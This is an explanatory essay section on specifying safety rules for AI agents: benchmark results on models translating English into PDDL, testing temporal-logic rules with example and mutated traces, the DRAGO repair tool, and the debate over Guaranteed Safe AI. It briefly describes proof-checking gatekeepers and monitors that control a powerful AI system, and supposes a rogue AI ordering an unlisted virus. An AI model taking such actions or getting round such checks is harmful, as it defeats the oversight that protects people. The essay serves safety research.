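*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. Its benchmark pairs 145,918 English descriptions with PDDL files from three simple worlds, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. Because two files can describe the same problem in different ways, a program turns each file into a graph, with a node for every object and every stated fact. It adds any facts the file omits that must hold in all reachable goal states. Then it checks whether the objects can be paired so that the two graphs are identical.

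Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model, a version of Gemma 2 27B trained on the task, reached 34.2%.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* relies heavily on these two figures when it calls specification the bottleneck for agent safety. But the figures date from 2024, and two later studies used the same benchmark: *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) and *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026). The table shows how often each model's first attempt described the right problem.

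| Model | Tested by | Problems | Right problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Zuo and colleagues | Whole test set | 24.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Rosa and colleagues | 60 | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Vaccarino and colleagues | 300 | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Rosa and colleagues | 59 | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Rosa and colleagues | 60 | 96.7% |

The 60 problems were probably not unusually easy, since GPT-4.1-mini scored low on them. Sonnet's 79.7% is also close to the highest score possible. Vaccarino and colleagues found that half of the floor-tile descriptions (3,086 of 6,172) contradict the PDDL files that should be their correct translations. This put 58 of the 300 problems out of reach, and Sonnet got 239 of the other 242 right. Rosa and colleagues' sample seems to have contained few of the faulty descriptions, since Opus could not otherwise have scored so high.

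Some of the early failures had little to do with meaning. Models often declared object types, which the block and ball worlds don't use, and accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

So the 24.8% figure is badly out of date for this task, but safety rules are harder to translate. Many of the benchmark's descriptions are sentences like "b2 is on b3", and each comes with a file that already defines "on". Someone who wants an agent to stay within its authority has no file that defines "authority". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found that leading models write well-formed temporal formulas more than 90% of the time, but it found no study that got the share of formulas with the wrong meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks.

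Rosa and colleagues also tried planning problems with durations and quantities. In 97% to 98% of cases, GPT-5.5's files passed every check that doesn't need a reference file, but they matched the reference exactly in only 7% to 13%. An equally good file that encodes the problem differently counts as a mismatch, so one can't tell from these figures how many files were wrong.

### Testing a rule on known cases

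Outside a benchmark there is usually no reference to compare with, so authors have to test a specification in other ways. They can start with cases whose right answer they know. Consider the requirement that an agent must not delete a file unless there is a backup:

for every file f, G (delete(f) → O backup(f)).

An agent backs up a report on Monday, edits it on Tuesday and deletes it on Wednesday. It has followed the rule, and the user has lost Tuesday's work. A verifier could prove that the agent follows this rule on every possible trace without preventing such a loss. The following revision requires that nobody has edited the file since a backup:

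for every file f, G (delete(f) → (¬edit(f) S backup(f))).

| What happens | Acceptable? | First rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up, delete | yes | allows | allows |
| Delete | no | forbids | forbids |
| Back up, edit, delete | no | allows | forbids |
| Back up, edit, back up, delete | yes | allows | allows |
| Back up (the copy is empty), delete | no | allows | allows |

An author who tried only the first two cases would see the first rule pass. Both rules get the last case wrong because the log records the failed backup as a backup. No formula built from these three propositions can distinguish the last case from the first, so the author has to change what `backup` means, for example by having the software compare the copy with the original.

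Authors may not think of the third case, but a program can generate it by *mutation*, which means making small changes to a good case, such as dropping or inserting a step. A person then judges whether each altered trace is acceptable. Mutating the rule also shows what the tests miss. If the only tests are the first two rows, both rules get the same verdicts, so the tests don't check whether the backup is current.

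Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, built an evaluation named COINS out of such cases. It covers 164 small programming problems, with specifications in the language of Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. One problem is to sort every third number in a list and leave the others in place. Its specification has three conditions:

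- the output contains the same numbers as the input
- the other positions don't change
- the numbers in every third position are in ascending order.

Without the first condition, a program could turn 5, 1, 3, 2, 8, 9, 4 into 0, 1, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0 and still satisfy the specification.

Each problem comes with an average of 756 correct input-output pairs and ten incorrect ones, which come from adding small errors to a correct program. A language model tries to prove that the specification accepts each correct pair. If it can also prove that the specification accepts an incorrect pair, the specification is too loose.

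Gemini 3 Pro Preview's specifications passed for 46 of the 164 problems, and GPT-5's for 25. Even when experts wrote the specifications, Gemini could prove that they accepted all the correct pairs for only 50 problems, so the score depends heavily on the strength of the prover. The paper stresses that a successful proof is good evidence about a specification, but a failed one may only mean that the prover wasn't strong enough.

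Every specification that passed the tests on correct pairs also passed those on incorrect pairs, so the incorrect pairs eliminated none. Yang and colleagues infer that specifications which pass so many tests are usually tight enough for programs this simple. They may be right, but the test is lenient, because no proof is required when the language model judges that a specification rejects an incorrect pair.

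### Rules that never apply

The file rule also holds on every trace without a deletion. If the logging software records deletions as `remove`, then `delete` is never true and the rule holds *vacuously*, whatever the agent does. The traffic-sign proofs of Xie and colleagues may have had this problem.

The author can use a solver to look for a trace that contains a deletion and satisfies the rule. If none exists, the rule forbids all deletions, perhaps because its conditions contradict each other. The author can also search recorded traces for the event that should trigger the rule. Only the second test would reveal the mismatch between `remove` and `delete`, because the formula has no logical fault.

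DRAGO, a tool from Vaccarino and colleagues, runs checks of the first kind automatically. For logic problems, it uses a solver to check whether the premises are consistent, since anything can be proved from contradictory premises. For planning problems, it compares the number of objects in the English text with the number in the file. If a set of constraints has no solution, it removes them in turn to find the ones that conflict. A language model then repairs the specification, and DRAGO keeps the repair only if the checks find fewer problems. Across five benchmarks, the share of correct answers was on average 12.9 percentage points higher than with the models' first drafts.

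On the logic problems, DRAGO's checks flagged 95.3% of the wrong specifications from two Claude models, but also 42.6% of the correct ones. The main error the checks can miss is a forgotten constraint, because the specification still runs and has a solution without it. The first version of the file rule has this fault.

### Asking for a second opinion

Without such checks, language models are unreliable reviewers. In the same experiments, models reviewing their own logic specifications found fault with 90.6% of the correct ones. Across all the benchmarks, their repairs broke 11.8% of the initially correct specifications, while DRAGO's broke 1.3%.

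Rosa and colleagues inspected 24 planning files by hand and compared their judgements with those of a language-model critic:

| | Critic accepted | Critic rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the description | 9 | 8 |
| Not faithful | 3 | 4 |

The critic was right about 13 of the 24 files, fewer than the 17 it would have got right by accepting every file. A stronger critic might do better, since the one in the main experiments was the small model GPT-4.1-mini, and 24 files are too few for a precise estimate.

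Another approach is to have several authors formalise the same requirement independently, then use a solver to find a trace on which their versions give different verdicts. If one author had written the first file rule and another the revised one, the solver could return "back up, edit, delete". The authors would then have to decide which verdict they wanted, but they wouldn't have to think of the case themselves.

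Comparing several formalisations of the same problem doesn't reveal mistakes that they all share. Vaccarino and colleagues had models write three formalisations of each problem. On 500 difficult logic problems, the three versions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on only 7, although about 114 of its answers were wrong in a typical run. Comparing the versions would therefore have missed more than 100 errors. Formalisations by different people or different models should be more independent than three from one model. But the AI-written programs that Ron and colleagues tested also shared many errors, even though they came from several companies' models.

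That leaves human review, which is slow. Experts took several person-weeks to write and cross-check the specifications for the 164 programming problems, and Yang and colleagues still don't claim that the specifications are beyond doubt. Example traces make review easier, because someone who can't read temporal logic can still judge whether "back up, edit, delete" is acceptable. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes NL2Spec, a translation tool that involves users earlier by having them clarify ambiguous requests before it finalizes a formula.

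### Specifications in ordinary language

Companies mostly write requirements such as honesty in prose. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are *model specs*, documents that state in ordinary language how a developer's models should behave. A verifier can't use them, but authors can test them in some of the same ways as formal specifications.

Suppose a model spec told an AI shop assistant to follow the shop's instructions and never to mislead a customer. If the shop has forty pairs of a shoe and instructs the assistant to say that two are left, no reply can satisfy both rules. If the rules were written as formulas, a solver could search for situations like this one. When they are written in prose, a person or a language model has to think of such situations.

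The author could resolve this conflict by giving honesty priority. But if the shop only tells the assistant not to discuss stock levels, that priority doesn't settle whether silence misleads the customer, which depends on what the author meant by "mislead".

Developers can give a test case to several readers and ask each of them separately what the specification requires. If the readers disagree, the specification is ambiguous there, and the model's answer can't show whether the model complies. If they agree and the model does something else, the specification may be clear and the training at fault. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* separates a constitution from the training that enforces it for a similar reason, since the constitution is a specification and the training is a way of getting a model to follow it. Even if all the readers agree, that only shows that the text is clear, and its author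 may still have meant something else.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to build safety on proofs in spite of these difficulties. Its approach has three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which says which effects are acceptable
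- a *verifier*, which checks that an output satisfies the specification according to the world model.

In the version that many supporters favour, a powerful AI system proposes an action or plan with a proof that it is safe. A simple gatekeeper checks the proof and allows the proposal only if the proof is valid. As with Agent-C, nobody has to verify the AI system's network.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, thinks supporters of formal verification claim too much, but does not oppose it. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) raises the familiar problem of scale, which a gatekeeper avoids. Its more serious objection is to the world model: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Someone now has to show that the model matches reality closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the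 time working out directly what could go wrong.

The two sides disagree most clearly about machines that make DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines come with safety proofs. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean a proof that each DNA sequence is harmless to humans, which would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders reply that they meant a much simpler property, namely that the machine makes only sequences on a list approved by biosafety experts.

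A machine can check that property, and it would stop a rogue AI system from ordering an unlisted virus. But the experts still have to decide which sequences are safe, and the proof would hold even if they had approved a dangerous one. The reply makes the proof feasible by leaving the hardest part of the specification to people. This seems sensible, as long as nobody describes the result as a proof that the DNA is harmless.

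Other critics add that a proof applies to a mathematical description, not to the physical machine, which may have a defect or a back door. They also doubt that anyone can model the people an AI system affects, such as readers a chatbot's answer might mislead.

Supporters answer that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as its range of predictions always includes what really happens. For instance, a model might be built on only the assumption that a car's brakes slow it by at least 6 metres per second every second. A car braking from 12 metres per second would then stop within 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 metres. This guarantee still holds if the real car stops sooner.

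On ice, though, the brakes might manage only 2 metres per second every second, and the car would need 36 metres. The proof contains no error, but its assumption is false. Supporters would therefore add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what the sensors record and switches to a cautious backup controller when they diverge. This amounts to a conditional guarantee with a check on the condition, which is ordinary engineering practice, although some critics find it inconsistent because they think a real guarantee would need no monitor. The monitor also has to detect the ice early enough, since detecting it only when the driver brakes may be too late.

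Supporters also point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions, and that they write theirs down where others can examine them. This is an advantage over a test suite whose assumptions nobody has stated. At least some supporters recommend the approach for domains that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but consider natural language too open for a formal definition of a safe chatbot. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to about the behaviours that people most want from chatbots.

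Safeguarded AI, the best-known programme for putting these ideas into practice, has changed direction since Dalrymple founded it at ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It originally aimed to show that the most capable AI could be economically useful in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, as Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*. In a November interview, ARIA (2025) said the programme had stopped the selection process for TA2, one of its planned strands. Another strand, TA1, had focused on controlling physical systems and now also covers verifying software and hardware.

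According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now concentrates on mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity because AI is progressing rapidly. Dalrymple is now a technical advisor, and Nora Ammann directs the programme. ARIA still accepts funding applications, which it reviews quarterly, but it expects to support only a few projects this way.

The change moves ARIA's work to a field where the critics' objections have less force, though ARIA doesn't present it as a concession. A requirement such as "this program never writes outside its own memory" has an exact meaning, and proving it requires a model of the computer but not of the people who use it.
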